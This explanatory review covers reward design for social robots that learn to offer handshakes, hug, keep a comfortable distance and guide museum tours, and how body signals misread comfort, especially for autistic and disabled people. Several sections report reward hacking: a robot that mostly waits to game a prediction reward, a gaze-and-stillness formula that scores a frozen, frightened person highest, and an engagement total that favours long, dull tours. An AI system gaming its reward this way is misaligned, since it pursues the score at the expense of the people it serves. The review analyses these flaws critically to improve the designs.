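A live trial suggests that a penalty of 0.1 restrains the robot very little. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, took the robot back to a public place and ran it for 600 steps a day. People accepted 48% of the hands offered by the policy from the first experiment, and 17% of those offered by a robot choosing actions at random. Since 17% is above the 9% threshold, even a robot that could not see would earn more reward by offering its hand than by never offering it. It would roughly break even at a penalty of 0.2, and would do better to keep its hand down at 0.5. However, each figure comes from a single day, and acceptance would presumably fall if the robot offered its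 hand constantly.

Later rewards can change the threshold a great deal. Let *w* be the return the robot expects if it waits, and *r* the return it can still expect after a refusal. If the encounter ends with a handshake, offering pays when

$$p > \frac{c + w - r}{1 + c - r}$$

In the lobby example, *w* and *r* were both 0.81, which gave the threshold of 0.34 for a penalty of 0.1. If a refused offer instead made the person leave, *r* would be 0 and the threshold would rise to 0.83. A robot can learn to be this cautious only if its training data include cases where it loses a later handshake because it made a badly timed offer.

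### Who should set the rate

The penalty determines how many unwelcome offers one welcome offer makes up for. At 0.1, one handshake makes up for ten refusals, but the person who enjoys the handshake is usually not one of the ten who didn't want it. In this experiment, the researchers chose five penalties to compare, and three volunteers looking at recorded images in effect chose among them, while the people who met the robot had no say.

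A better procedure would be to choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. A hospital manager can say how sure the robot should be before it offers a patient its hand, but cannot easily say whether the penalty for a refused hand should be 0.1 or 0.5. For a required chance *q* that the hand will be accepted, the penalty is *q*/(1 − *q*). If the robot should be at least 90% sure on a hospital ward, the penalty would need to be 9. At a trade fair, 33% might be enough, which gives a penalty of 0.5. The people the robot will approach, or staff who can speak for them, could choose the threshold before training. The engineers would still need to check the result, because later rewards shift the threshold and the robot's estimate of *p* may be wrong.

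### How much of the behaviour was random

The people who met Pepper during the 14 days mostly met a robot that was acting at random. The probability ε of a random action was to fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over 28,000 steps. But the robot communicated with its computer over a wireless connection, and slow internet at some locations meant that it completed only 13,938 steps. At that point,

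$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{13{,}938}{28{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

About 55% of the robot's choices were therefore still random at the end, and about 78% were random over the whole period. One in four random choices was a handshake, so the robot offered its hand roughly 2,700 times without regard to what the person was doing.

Random actions are useful for Q-learning because it can estimate the value of a good policy from data gathered with a poor one. They also gave the robot many examples of people refusing, but those people were strangers in a cafeteria, and the reward recorded any annoyance they felt only as −0.1. Later systems do most of this trial and error in simulation.

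The robot was also slow. It made 13,938 decisions in 56 hours of interaction, or about one every 14 seconds. A person could raise a hand, get no response and lower it again between two decisions.

### A reward for predicting people

In the 2018 paper, Qureshi and colleagues tried rewarding the robot for actions with predictable results instead of for handshakes. They used the recordings from the first experiment to train a second network that predicted, for a given scene and action, whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow. The robot received 1 when all three predictions were right, −0.1 when all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise. They reasoned that people prefer actions whose consequences they can foresee, so a robot that did the same would behave more like a person.

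On the recorded situations, the resulting policy matched three volunteers' judgement 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the older policy. In the live trial, people accepted 51% of its handshakes and 48% of the older policy's. Each policy was tested for one day, so that difference could easily be chance.

The reward also had a loophole, which the researchers say the robot "hacked". When they raised the penalty for wrong predictions to values such as 1, the robot mostly waited. People are easier to predict when the robot waits, because waving or offering a hand changes what they do. A robot that holds back for this reason can look considerate, but it has learned nothing about whether people want to be left alone. As the formula is written, correctly predicting that someone will ignore the robot earns the same reward as correctly predicting a smile and a handshake.

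### Humanoids that respond with the whole body

Humanoids in 2026 can respond to a gesture by hugging, linking arms or giving a high-five, and they learn most of this from recordings of people. Three recent systems for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, start from motion capture of two people interacting and replace one of them with the robot. Copying the joint angles directly does not work because the robot is shorter than most adults, so its hand may miss the partner's. The researchers therefore adjust the motion so that hands, arms and backs still touch where they did in the recording.

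In *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a policy, D-STAR, to reproduce the adjusted recordings. One part of the network estimates the phase of the interaction (preparation, act or follow-up) to determine when the robot should move. Another tracks distances and directions between the two bodies to determine where it should move. Five times a second, the policy plans the next two seconds of motion, and a lower-level controller carries out the plan. In simulation, the robot completed 100% of hugs, 61.3% of handshakes and 40.7% of high-fives. A hug leaves more room for error than meeting a moving palm, which may explain the order. The real robot performed all three, but the paper gives no success rates for it.

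Shibata and colleagues give reinforcement learning a larger role. In simulation, a first policy with full knowledge of the partner's position earns reward for making the recorded contacts. The main reward term is exp(−50*d*²), where *d* is the distance in metres between the robot's contact point and the matching point on the partner. This term equals 1 at contact, 0.61 at 10 cm and 0.14 at 20 cm, and the robot receives it in full only if it also senses a force of at least 1 newton. A second policy then learns to imitate the first using only a depth image and the robot's joint sensors. Each of five interactions has a separate policy. On the real robot, an earlier version of these policies succeeded in 31 of 50 trials. Hugs and pats on the back each succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and handshakes, high-fives and linked arms each succeeded in 5 of 10.

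Maluleke and colleagues built Social Humanoid, a system that responds to a gesture without anyone having to name it. Its model uses the partner's recent movements to predict what both the partner and the robot will do next, and the robot then makes the movements predicted for it. They trained the model on 260 hours of interaction. In tests with four participants and 30 trials for each of six interactions, the robot failed in 10% of the high-fives and succeeded in all other trials. Success meant that it reacted appropriately and finished without falling or needing the operator. They note that this measures execution, and that they have not tested whether people find the responses natural, timely or safe.

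| System | How it learned the response | What chooses the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, Qureshi and colleagues | reward for a touched hand, among people | the learned policy |
| D-STAR, Huang and colleagues | imitation of recordings | a text command |
| REACT, Shibata and colleagues | contact rewards in simulation, then imitation | a vision-language model, in simulation only |
| Social Humanoid, Maluleke and colleagues | a generative model of recordings | the model, after an operator engages it |

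Pepper is the only one of the four robots that learned from its reward whether to make contact. The newer robots move far better, but none has a number like *c* that sets how sure the robot must be before it makes contact. In D-STAR, whoever gives the command decides whether the robot should make contact. In the other two, the decision depends on the training data and a large model's output, so a hospital has no single setting to inspect or change.

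### What happens in a third of a second

Social Humanoid takes a median of 308 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a command for the robot's joints. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 0.31 m in that time. In the slowest 5% of cases, the delay is at least 376 milliseconds, long enough for the hand to travel about 0.38 m. Two optional settings that make the motion smoother and more tolerant of network delays raise the median delay to 541 milliseconds and the distance to about 0.54 m.

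Prediction makes up for some of this delay. If a hand is rising towards a high-five, the model can predict where it will be and send the robot's palm there. But if the person changes their mind halfway, the robot continues with the old plan until it has processed new images, so the delay matters most when someone pulls back. D-STAR has a similar limit because it makes a new plan only every 200 milliseconds, and the camera and computation add to the delay.

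### Misread gestures

A palm raised to mean "stop" looks much like the start of a high-five. The six interactions in the Social Humanoid trials were a handshake, a wave, a high-five, a hug, a bend and linked arms, so the 30 trials of each do not show what the robot would do when someone signals it to keep away. The REACT trials required even less of an invitation. For hugs, pats on the back and linked arms, the partner stood still, and the trial succeeded if the robot walked up and completed the contact. That is a fair test of movement and balance, but a robot that behaved this way in a lobby would treat anyone standing still as willing to be touched.

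REACT's vision-language model checks whether the partner is inviting contact. In the published simulation, it selected a hug when the partner opened their arms, and later switched to a handshake. Shibata and colleagues show this in one continuous run and do not report how often the model misreads a pose.

Even a policy that usually interprets people correctly makes mistakes with physical contact. In the 2018 study's retest of the original Pepper policy, the robot offered its hand in 8.7% of the situations where the volunteers preferred something else. It also recognised only 69% of the situations that called for a wave. A mistimed wave does little harm, while an unwanted hug could frighten or hurt someone. The threshold formula can reflect this difference if each action has its own penalty. A robot that is 80% sure someone wants a hug should go ahead if the penalty for an unwanted hug is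 1, but not if it is 9. In the second case, it could wave instead and see how the person responds.

A robot can also make its mistakes less serious by leaving the last movement to the person. Pepper lifted its hand to a fixed height and held it there for about three seconds, so a handshake happened only if someone reached out. REACT's handshake policy moves the robot's hand towards the partner's, and a trial counts as successful when the hands come within about 15 cm of each other, even if they never touch. A designer could stop the robot's hand at that distance and let the person close the gap.

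People misread the robot too, especially when several of them stand in front of it and cannot tell which one it is greeting. In *Show, Attend and Interact*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) kept the same four actions and rewards but added a network that weights some parts of the image more than others. The robot turned its head and body towards the part with the most weight to show people where its attention was. The lack of such cues is still a problem. Maluleke and colleagues report that their humanoid, which has no facial expressions or eye contact, is hard to interpret and makes encounters awkward.

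### How a policy can represent "no"

Pepper's state covered less than a second of video, so the robot could not tell a person who had declined its hand and stayed in the same place from a new arrival. In the live trial, Qureshi and colleagues saw a related problem after successful handshakes. If the person stayed there, Pepper offered its hand again, and after a few seconds people stopped responding to it.

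Memory would let the robot stop offering its hand to someone who is probably unwilling to shake it. Suppose that half of the people who stand in front of the robot are willing to shake hands, and that a willing person takes an offered hand 80% of the time. The first offer then has a 40% chance of success. After one refusal, the person is probably unwilling, and the chance falls to 13%. After two refusals, it falls to 3%. A robot that remembers refusals and has a penalty of 0.1 (a threshold of 9%) would offer its hand twice and then stop. With a penalty of 0.2 or 0.5, it would stop after one refusal. A robot without memory would estimate 40% every time and keep offering its hand.

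Memory alone therefore does not make a robot accept the first "no". To ensure that it does, a designer has to set the penalty high enough or add a fixed rule against a second offer unless the person reaches out. The robot must also detect whether it is still facing the same person. The 2018 paper suggests face recognition, but the robot would not have to identify anyone if it only needed to remember a refusal until the person leaves. Social Humanoid already tracks each person's position from frame to frame so that it keeps responding to the same partner, and a designer could attach a record of refusals to that track.

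The reward also has to distinguish a refusal from other outcomes. Pepper received the same reward, −0.1, whether someone stepped back from its hand, was busy taking a photograph, or was not there. Pushing the hand away would have triggered the touch sensor, so the robot would have recorded a successful handshake, closed its fingers and said "Nice to meet you".

A policy also needs an action to take after a person refuses. Pepper's closest option was to wait and move its head. The vision-language model for the café robot could choose to leave. REACT's controller has a retreat state, but the robot enters it only when it has lost sight of the partner. Once the robot has selected an interaction, the choice stays locked for a fixed period. If the partner is then still visible but far away, as someone who backs away to end a hug would be, the robot approaches again.

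### Withdrawal and letting go

A person may also want to stop a handshake or hug after contact has begun. Robots trained on recordings learn to let go because the people in the recordings did. D-STAR's follow-up phase covers this part. Before testing on the real robot, Huang and colleagues edited the recordings so that in this phase the robot stands still and its arms return to a neutral position over 16 frames, about a third of a second at 50 frames per second. In one REACT demonstration, the robot approached, held the embrace briefly, let go, stepped back and then approached again, completing three hugs in about 30 seconds. Shibata and colleagues present this as evidence that the skill is repeatable. In ordinary use, a robot should start another hug only after a sign that the person wants one.

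A robot that lets go at the usual time may not have learned to let go when someone wants it to. In REACT's training, the simulated partner follows a recording and never decides to leave early. The researchers also removed 255 of 1,355 clips because the movement did not match the named interaction, which would probably exclude a hug that one person broke off. The contact reward could make the problem worse. If the partner pulled back while the recording still specified contact, the reward would drop as it does when the robot misses, and training would favour reaching after them. Shibata and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a safe way for the robot to abort when a partner pulls away.

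Detecting the withdrawal is difficult too. During a hug, the partner's body fills the robot's camera view and hides the arms that might be letting go. When Shibata and colleagues replaced the depth image with a standard program that estimates the partner's pose, the share of recorded contacts that the robot reproduced fell from 38.0% to 5.7% for hugs and from 78.6% to 8.2% for handshakes. A camera outside the robot, like the one on a tripod in Social Humanoid, can capture more of both bodies, but most lobbies will not have one in the right place. A push against the robot's arms or chest would be a more direct signal, if the robot can sense it and yield.

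For now, Social Humanoid relies on an operator. The robot stands still until someone other than its partner engages it, and the operator can return it to standing if its behaviour looks unsafe. The software also returns it to standing if two successive predictions differ too much. These precautions are sensible for a laboratory, but an operator needs time to notice that a person is uncomfortable. The return to standing is also not designed for ending a hug, and the arms could press against the person as they come down. Maluleke and colleagues note that the lower-level controller does not adapt to contact forces.

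A robot that hugs people needs a release that the person can trigger. It could open its arms before making any other movement whenever it detects a steady push away from its body, after a fixed time, or when a sensor fails. To learn to respond to the push, it would have to train with partners who sometimes pull away, and be rewarded for letting them go.

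## Using body signals as a measure of comfort

People sometimes show discomfort plainly by pushing a robot away, but the robot usually has to infer it from how they move, where they look, or signals from their heart and skin. The Robovie II experiment by Mitsunaga and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in August 2008, was an early attempt to learn from such signals without stopping to ask the person.

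### A reward made of movement and gaze

The robot, a wheeled humanoid, spent 30 minutes with each of 15 subjects. During that time it adjusted six parameters: three distances (for intimate, personal and social interactions), the share of time it met the person's gaze, how long it waited before a gesture, and how fast it gestured. The reward was

$$R = -0.2\,m + 500\,g$$

where *m* is how far the person moved, in millimetres, and *g* is the share of the time they looked at the robot. The formula assumes that people who are at ease stay put and look at the robot, and that people who are not shift about and look away.

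The robot learned by a simple policy-gradient method:

1. It made several variants of its current settings. In each variant, every parameter went up by a small fixed amount, went down by that amount, or stayed the same, at random.
2. It tried each variant on the person and recorded the reward.
3. For each parameter, it averaged the rewards of the variants that had raised it, lowered it and left it alone.
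4. If leaving the parameter alone had the best average, it made no change. Otherwise it moved the parameter towards the better side, in proportion to the difference between the averages for "up" and "down".

This is quick enough to use on a real person, but the averages are noisy. With ten variants, for example, each average comes from three or four interactions. If the person glances out of the window during one interaction and their gaze drops from 70% to 40%, that interaction loses 150 points and the average loses about 40 to 50. All six parameters also change at once, so a reaction to a fast gesture also counts for or against the distance the robot was keeping.

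For most subjects, only some of the six parameters settled near the subject's preferred values. Across the group, there was no statistically significant overall gain.

### How fear can earn the highest reward

A few invented cases show what the formula pays for.

| Person | Time spent looking | Movement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, glances around | 70% | 400 mm | 270 |
| Frightened, freezes and stares | 100% | 0 mm | 500 |
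| Frightened, backs away while watching the robot | 100% | 500 mm | 400 |
| Blind and relaxed, listens | 0% | 400 mm | −80 |

The frightened person who freezes neither moves nor looks away from the robot, so they get the maximum score, and changing the weights on movement and gaze would not help. Even the person who retreats half a metre scores well above the relaxed one, because one percentage point of gaze counts as much as 25 mm of movement.

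The robot compares rewards within one person's session, so the problem is a reward that rises as that person becomes more afraid, not a higher reward from a frightened person than from a relaxed one. One of Mitsunaga's subjects stared more when the robot moved too fast, so a faster robot would have earned more reward with that person.

The researchers also aborted three runs because the subjects showed their discomfort only in words and facial expression. An observer in the room could tell they were unhappy, but the formula includes neither signal, so the robot had no information that would lead it to change its behavior.

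### What current sensors pick up

A robot that knew how comfortable a person was could learn to act on it. In *Adaptive Robot Behavior Based on Human Comfort Using Reinforcement Learning*, Gonzalez-Santocildes, Vazquez and Eguiluz (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to sort coloured balls near a simulated person, and gave it the person's comfort level on a scale from 1 to 10. At the highest comfort level, the arm's average distance from the person was about 25% shorter than at the lowest, and it needed about 12% fewer steps. They leave open how to measure comfort in real time. If the robot overestimated a frightened person's comfort, the arm would work closer to them.

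Eye-tracking is one candidate. For *SensHRPS*, 19 people chatted with Ameca, a 187 cm humanoid with a silicone face, for three minutes at each of four distances from 2 m down to 0.5 m. They rated their comfort out of 10, and *SensHRPS* counts 8 or more as comfortable. The best classifier was a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests, and it relied most on the smallest diameter the pupil reached. On people it had not seen before, it was right 67% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.73. (F1 combines the share of cases a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

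Those figures are weaker than they look. The published scores are consistent with 76 recordings, where the tree correctly classified 34 of 49 comfortable ones and 17 of 27 uncomfortable ones. A program that always answered "comfortable" would have been right 64% of the time with an F1 of 0.78, which is higher than the tree's. The tree is still more useful because it detects some discomfort and the constant answer detects none, but it missed 10 of the 27 uncomfortable recordings.

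The study also suggests that results from conversations between people may not carry over to robots. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, reached an F1 of 0.87 in an earlier experiment with human partners but only 0.57 with Ameca. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the earlier experiment counted only a perfect 10 as comfortable. Pupil size is also harder to use outside the lab, because pupils respond to light. The researchers kept the lighting constant, which isn't possible in a lobby with windows.

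Sensors worn on the body have not solved the problem of measuring comfort. In *MultiPhysio-HRC*, Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues (2025) recorded heart, skin, muscle, breathing, brain and voice signals from 55 people. The participants did timed mental arithmetic and walked a plank above a virtual building, and 42 of them returned to take apart e-bike batteries, by hand and with a robot arm. Standard classifiers were used to label each task as low, medium or high stress for that person. On people they had not been trained on, the classifiers did about as well as guessing, even though the researchers had scaled each person's signals to that person's own minimum and maximum, which a robot meeting a stranger would not know. The heart, skin, muscle and breathing features also summarised 60 seconds at a time, which is longer than a passer-by stays near a robot.

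Skin conductance can rise with effort, novelty or pleasure as well as fear, so an accurate reading does not necessarily indicate discomfort. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot with arms guided 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a 10 m path. Participants walked beside it without contact, held its wrist, linked arms with it, or rested a forearm on its forearm. They rated forearm contact highest, at 8.9 out of 10, and linked arms lowest, at 7.4, while walking without contact scored 8.6. Forearm contact and linked arms both produced larger skin-conductance responses than walking without contact. A robot rewarded for keeping these responses small would have avoided the contact people liked best, and could not have distinguished it from the contact they liked least.

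Leven and colleagues could use heart recordings from only 14 of the 24 participants. They discarded all the facial-expression data because of uneven lighting, the distance to the cameras, and participants looking down as they walked. Older people in a hospital corridor would probably also look down to see where they put their feet, so a robot there would have the same gap in its data.

### Faces that show nothing

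Facial expression is still a common measure of comfort. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which an open-source program finds the face and assigns it to one of seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. None of these classes covers polite unease, which is probably more common around a robot than disgust.

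The best evidence on how much faces reveal comes from *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock et al., 2025). Forty people each had six conversations with Furhat, a robot head that explained recipes and made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to report whether they had noticed a mistake. The study therefore recorded participants' own judgments, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every planted error.

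The participants had noticed the mistakes but often had not shown it. Programs trained on video of their faces could not find the exchanges they had flagged. The same method worked reasonably well on short clips of people who looked obviously confused, so poor software alone does not explain the failure. Seventeen human raters who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound did no better, and they disagreed with one another.

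| Signal | What the program or rater had to judge | Result | Result without looking at the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, *SensHRPS* | comfortable or not | 67% correct | 64% |
| Heart, skin, muscle and breathing, Bussolan and colleagues | three levels of stress | F1 of 0.30 to 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Brain activity, Bussolan and colleagues | three levels of stress | F1 of 0.34 to 0.37 | about 0.33 |
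| Face, Janssens and colleagues | mistakes the person noticed | AUC of 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Face and upper body, human raters, Janssens and colleagues | mistakes the person noticed | 56% correct | 70% |

AUC is the chance that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The 64% and 70% are the scores from always giving the more common answer.

A robot making a mistake in a recipe differs from a robot standing too close, and real fright may be easier to see. Janssens and colleagues acknowledge that the button may also have made people less expressive by giving them another way to complain. Posture was a somewhat better signal in other work they review. Trung and colleagues detected a robot's errors from head and shoulder movements with an AUC of up to 0.66. Their method worked less well on unfamiliar people and when the robot broke a social norm, which are the conditions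 a robot in a lobby would face.

Someone can cooperate smoothly with a robot without being comfortable. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Chen, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that people working with a robot performed equally well in all conditions, but made more bodily effort to do so when the temperature was uncomfortable.

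### People whom the signals misread

Such errors affect some people more than others. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used facial motion capture to compare how 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posed anger, happiness and sadness. They mapped every recording onto the same computer-generated face so that differences in face shape would not affect the result. Autistic participants' smiles were less exaggerated and did not reach the eyes. They showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows. A robot rewarded for smiles would therefore tend to receive less reward from an autistic person who was just as happy, and might learn to leave. The expressions were posed, though, and spontaneous ones could differ in other ways.

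Gaze is an even worse signal of comfort for some autistic people. *Deep learning based approach for Behavior classification* notes that keeping eye contact can distress them, and reports a finding that autistic children show more neutral expressions. If an autistic person looked away to stay comfortable, the reward under Mitsunaga's formula would fall, and the robot would keep changing its behaviour to get more eye contact.

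Better software may not be enough, because people make the same mistakes. *Autism Identification Based on the Intelligent Analysis of Facial Behaviors* describes research in which observers found autistic children's expressions awkward in motion but not in still images. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* finds that FaceReader, a commercial program, reads emotions about as well as non-autistic people do. The paper therefore rejects treating the program's output as an objective measure.

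Researchers have tried to adapt the programs. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf models perform inconsistently on neurodiverse groups. It combines the predictions of two such models for children interacting with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and checks the results against images labelled by a clinical psychologist. This is a sensible way to test the software, but the psychologist also judges from the outside, and the child may have felt something else.

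For children in general, approaching a robot and paying attention to it are poor evidence of safety or comfort, as the case of the boy kicked in Xinjiang suggests.

There is much less evidence about disabled people, but some of the errors follow from the formulas. The robot would get no reward for gaze from a blind person, so it could learn only from their movement. Someone with a tremor or involuntary movements would appear uncomfortable all the time. A wheelchair user with the brakes on cannot move back, so they would appear comfortable at any distance. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, which a classifier would label "neutral".

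Customs about eye contact, smiling at strangers and standing close also differ between countries. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) calls for personalised and culture-aware models to avoid systematic failures when robots interact with people. None of the accuracy figures above is broken down by culture, so a buyer could not tell from them how well a system would work in another culture.

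### People who move to help the robot

Distance seems a more reliable sign of comfort than a smile, since people who dislike a robot can stand farther away. But people also move for reasons unrelated to comfort. In *Robots Have Needs Too*, Mead and Matarić tested whether people would change their distance to help a robot understand them.

One hundred participants faced Bandit, a 1.3 m robot with a humanoid upper body. They told it to stop at the ideal distance for a conversation, which was 1.14 m on average. The robot then visited ten positions between 0.25 and 4.75 m away. At each one, participants used speech and pointing to give it five instructions to look at one of four boxes. The robot either looked at the right box or shook its head to signal that it had not understood. The researchers had fixed its success rate in advance at 20 of the 50 instructions for every participant. For 20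 participants, it succeeded on two of the five instructions at every position. For the other 80, it succeeded on all five at one distance, which varied by participant, and on fewer when it was closer or farther away.

Afterwards, participants chose their preferred distance again, then showed where they thought the robot had understood them best. The group whose robot performed equally well at every distance had moved back by 0.27 m, so Mead and Matarić subtracted that amount from the changes in the other group. After that correction, the people whose robot had a best distance had moved about 54% of the way from their original preference to that distance, and 93% of the way to where they believed it was. They had misjudged the best distance, and the fitted curve puts their estimate at only 2.8 m when the true distance was 4.25 m, and at 1.1 m when it was 0.75 m.

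The 93% is probably somewhat too high. Both changes subtract the same original preference, so any error in measuring that preference pushes the two towards a one-to-one match. Participants also answered the last two questions consecutively, using the same procedure, which may have encouraged similar answers. Asking for the ideal distance for a conversation also invites people to think about being understood. The general result still looks sound, because the robot's true best distance, which the researchers set, also predicted where people moved.

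The finding complicates any reward that treats distance as a preference. Suppose a robot has a weak microphone and people lean in so that it can hear them. If its reward counts a short distance as comfort, the robot will learn that people like it close, and may stay close even when it has nothing to hear. Replacing the microphone could then suddenly change people's "preferred" distance. Similarly, stepping back so that a camera can see one's arms is not a sign of discomfort. The distances measured in the previous sections are less likely to have this problem where the robot only approached or drove past, because people had no reason to help it hear or see.

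A designer can test for the effect by changing how well the robot understands people while keeping its body and movements the same. If people then stand at a different distance, part of that distance reflects the robot's needs. It also helps to record whether the person moved just after the robot failed to understand something.

### Acting on weak evidence

A weak signal can still be useful if the robot gives it the right weight. Suppose one person in five is uneasy near a robot, and the robot's detector is as good as the decision tree in *SensHRPS*, which flagged 63% of uncomfortable recordings but also 31% of comfortable ones. If the detector flags discomfort, the chance that the person is uneasy rises from 20% to 34%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 12%. A robot that has to be 90% sure someone is at ease before coming closer should stay where it is either way.

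A second detector of the same quality, also indicating comfort, would lower the chance of unease to about 7%, provided the two detectors' errors are unrelated. That condition is hard to meet, because someone who keeps a polite face may well keep still too, and then the second signal adds almost nothing. Combining measures that fail for different reasons is better. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), on robot limbs worn on the body, uses skin conductance to identify when a limb's approach aroused people, and questionnaires and interviews to learn how they felt about it. Estimates based on how the robot and the person move relative to each other, like those of Jafari and colleagues, could be another check, since they do not depend on reading anyone's face.

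When the robot has no reading, the chance of unease should stay at 20%. Simple rewards often get this wrong. If a tracker loses sight of someone and records no movement, Mitsunaga's formula deducts nothing, just as it would for a comfortable person standing still. A designer can avoid this by having the robot estimate a range for comfort and basing the reward on the low end. On a scale from 0 to 1, an action with an estimated comfort of 0.7, give or take 0.3, would count as 0.4. An action with an estimate of 0.6, give or take 0.05, would count as 0.55, so the robot would choose this second action, whose effect is more certain.

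However, the estimates will be least certain for people whose body signals are a poor guide to their comfort, so a robot that merely avoids uncertainty would learn to avoid autistic and disabled people and give them less help. When the robot is unsure, it should stay at its current distance and ask the person. Janssens and colleagues likewise recommend deliberately prompting people for feedback when a conversation needs it.

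In a lobby, one short question such as "Shall I come closer?" is enough, with a button, picture card or gesture as alternatives to speech. During development, researchers can ask more. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) includes questions on how nervous people felt, how threatening the robot was, and how vigilant they were. Answers about vigilance can help researchers tell whether people stared at the robot out of interest or because they were on guard. A team could collect such answers from the people its robot will serve, including children and disabled people, and check its sensor readings against those answers before using any of the signals as a reward.

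People's answers about their comfort are also imperfect evidence. In the walking study, average safety ratings for all four kinds of guidance were between 4.5 and 4.96 out of 5, which makes the four hard to tell apart. Participants also gave these ratings in an interview with the people who had invited them. Someone may also say yes to a robot out of politeness. A refusal or complaint is more reliable, since few people would invent one. The three subjects whose runs Mitsunaga's group had to abort had said they were uncomfortable, and a robot with speech recognition could have backed away as soon as they spoke.

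## What happens when engagement is the reward

Several designers have used engagement as the reward because a robot can watch people through its camera for as long as they stay, but cannot stop every passer-by to ask how they feel. They estimate engagement from where people look, how they stand or how long they keep interacting. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) notes that such estimates usually rely on labels from outside observers, who can mistake an uneasy stare for interest.

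### Eight weeks in a museum

Lindsey is a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and moving eyes that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England. Over an early 103-day period it gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes letting the robot learn how to keep people interested for longer.

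The robot offered four tours, each with five or six stops. In the original version, it visited the stops in the same order every time, and the visitor chose whether to hear more about each exhibit. In the learning version, the robot chose both the order and whether to add the extra description. It based these choices on which stops it had already visited, what it had just done, and how engaged the visitors had looked as it did so.

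The reward came from a neural network that scored the view from the robot's head camera from 0 to 1 about once a second. The software averaged the scores over each action, such as driving to an exhibit or describing it, and classed the average as low, medium or high. It then drew the reward at random from the matching third of the scale, so the expected reward was 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6. To make the robot explore, the learning algorithm added a bonus to actions the robot had rarely tried. The bonus was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so an action tried once got about ten times the bonus of one tried 100 times.

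The robot learned for eight weeks from December 2021, then went back to the original tour for two weeks as a check. During the learning weeks, visitors saw 22.8% more stops, and the share of tours they completed rose by over 30%. Both figures fell back in the check weeks, so the improvement was not simply due to people staying longer in museums after lockdown. The improvement was modest, because if the completion rate rose by 30% from the earlier 18%, about three in four tours still ended early.

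Learning may also not fully explain the longer tours. The original robot let visitors choose whether to hear the extra description, which gave them a natural moment to leave. Removing that choice could have lengthened the tours by itself. The study did not include a fixed tour without the choice, which would have shown the size of this effect.

Detected engagement, which the robot was meant to maximise, fell during the learning weeks. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made visitors harder for the software to read. But engagement was also lower than in the two check weeks that followed, so masks can explain the drop only if fewer visitors wore them in the check weeks. Fewer may have, because England's legal requirement to wear masks in most indoor public places ended on 27 January 2022, about ten days before the learning phase ended. A fairer test would compare the last learning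 week with the two check weeks, since all three came after the rule ended.

### Why longer tours earned more

The reward formula suggests another explanation. Every action earned something above zero, and the algorithm added the rewards up without discounting. An extra stop therefore raised the total however bored the visitor looked, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that the formula favours longer tours. A long, fairly dull tour can beat a short one that visitors love:

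| Tour | Total reward | Total after subtracting 0.5 per action |
|---|---|---|
| Six actions at medium engagement | 6 × 1/2 = 3.0 | 0 |
| Three actions at high engagement | 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 | 1.0 |

Because the formula rewards total engagement, the robot can earn more reward while average engagement falls. If a visitor scores 0.8 on each of three actions and then leaves, the total is 2.4 and the average is 0.8. If the robot keeps the visitor for two more actions at 0.4, the total rises to 3.2 and the average falls to 0.64. Comparing engagement only at the first stop would help to separate this effect from the effect of masks, because at that point no tour has run longer than another.

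The formula also ignores how long an action takes, although Lindsey's actions lasted anywhere from seconds to minutes. The robot receives the average engagement during each action once as reward, so a designer who split one description into two would double the reward for it without changing what the visitor heard.

### Three rewards in a shopping mall

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested how much the choice of reward changes what a robot learns. For 12 days they placed Sota, a 28 cm humanoid, beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall to give directions and chat. In each encounter the robot used one of six speech styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It learned separately from three rewards, over 480 public encounters each:

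- a high rating, if the person afterwards gave at least 6 out of 7 for satisfaction
- a clear ending, if the conversation closed with thanks or a goodbye
- continued talk, if the person and the robot each spoke at least twice

Three of the researchers watched the camera feed live and decided the last two by majority vote.

The robot chose its style with a bandit method called Thompson sampling. For each style, it keeps a range of plausible success rates, which narrows as results come in. Before each encounter, it draws a random value from each range and uses the style with the highest draw. If it starts with no preference, a style that succeeds in three of its first five encounters has an average draw of 0.57, and a style that fails in all five has an average of 0.14, so the robot will rarely try the second style again.

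When ratings were the reward, the robot favoured normal speed, with detailed answers in half of the encounters and concise ones in a fifth. When clear endings were the reward, normal speed and concise answers did best. When continued talk was the reward, the robot mostly used slow, concise speech (42%) or fast, detailed speech (25%). Song and colleagues conclude that no single style is best and that operators should choose the reward to match their goal.

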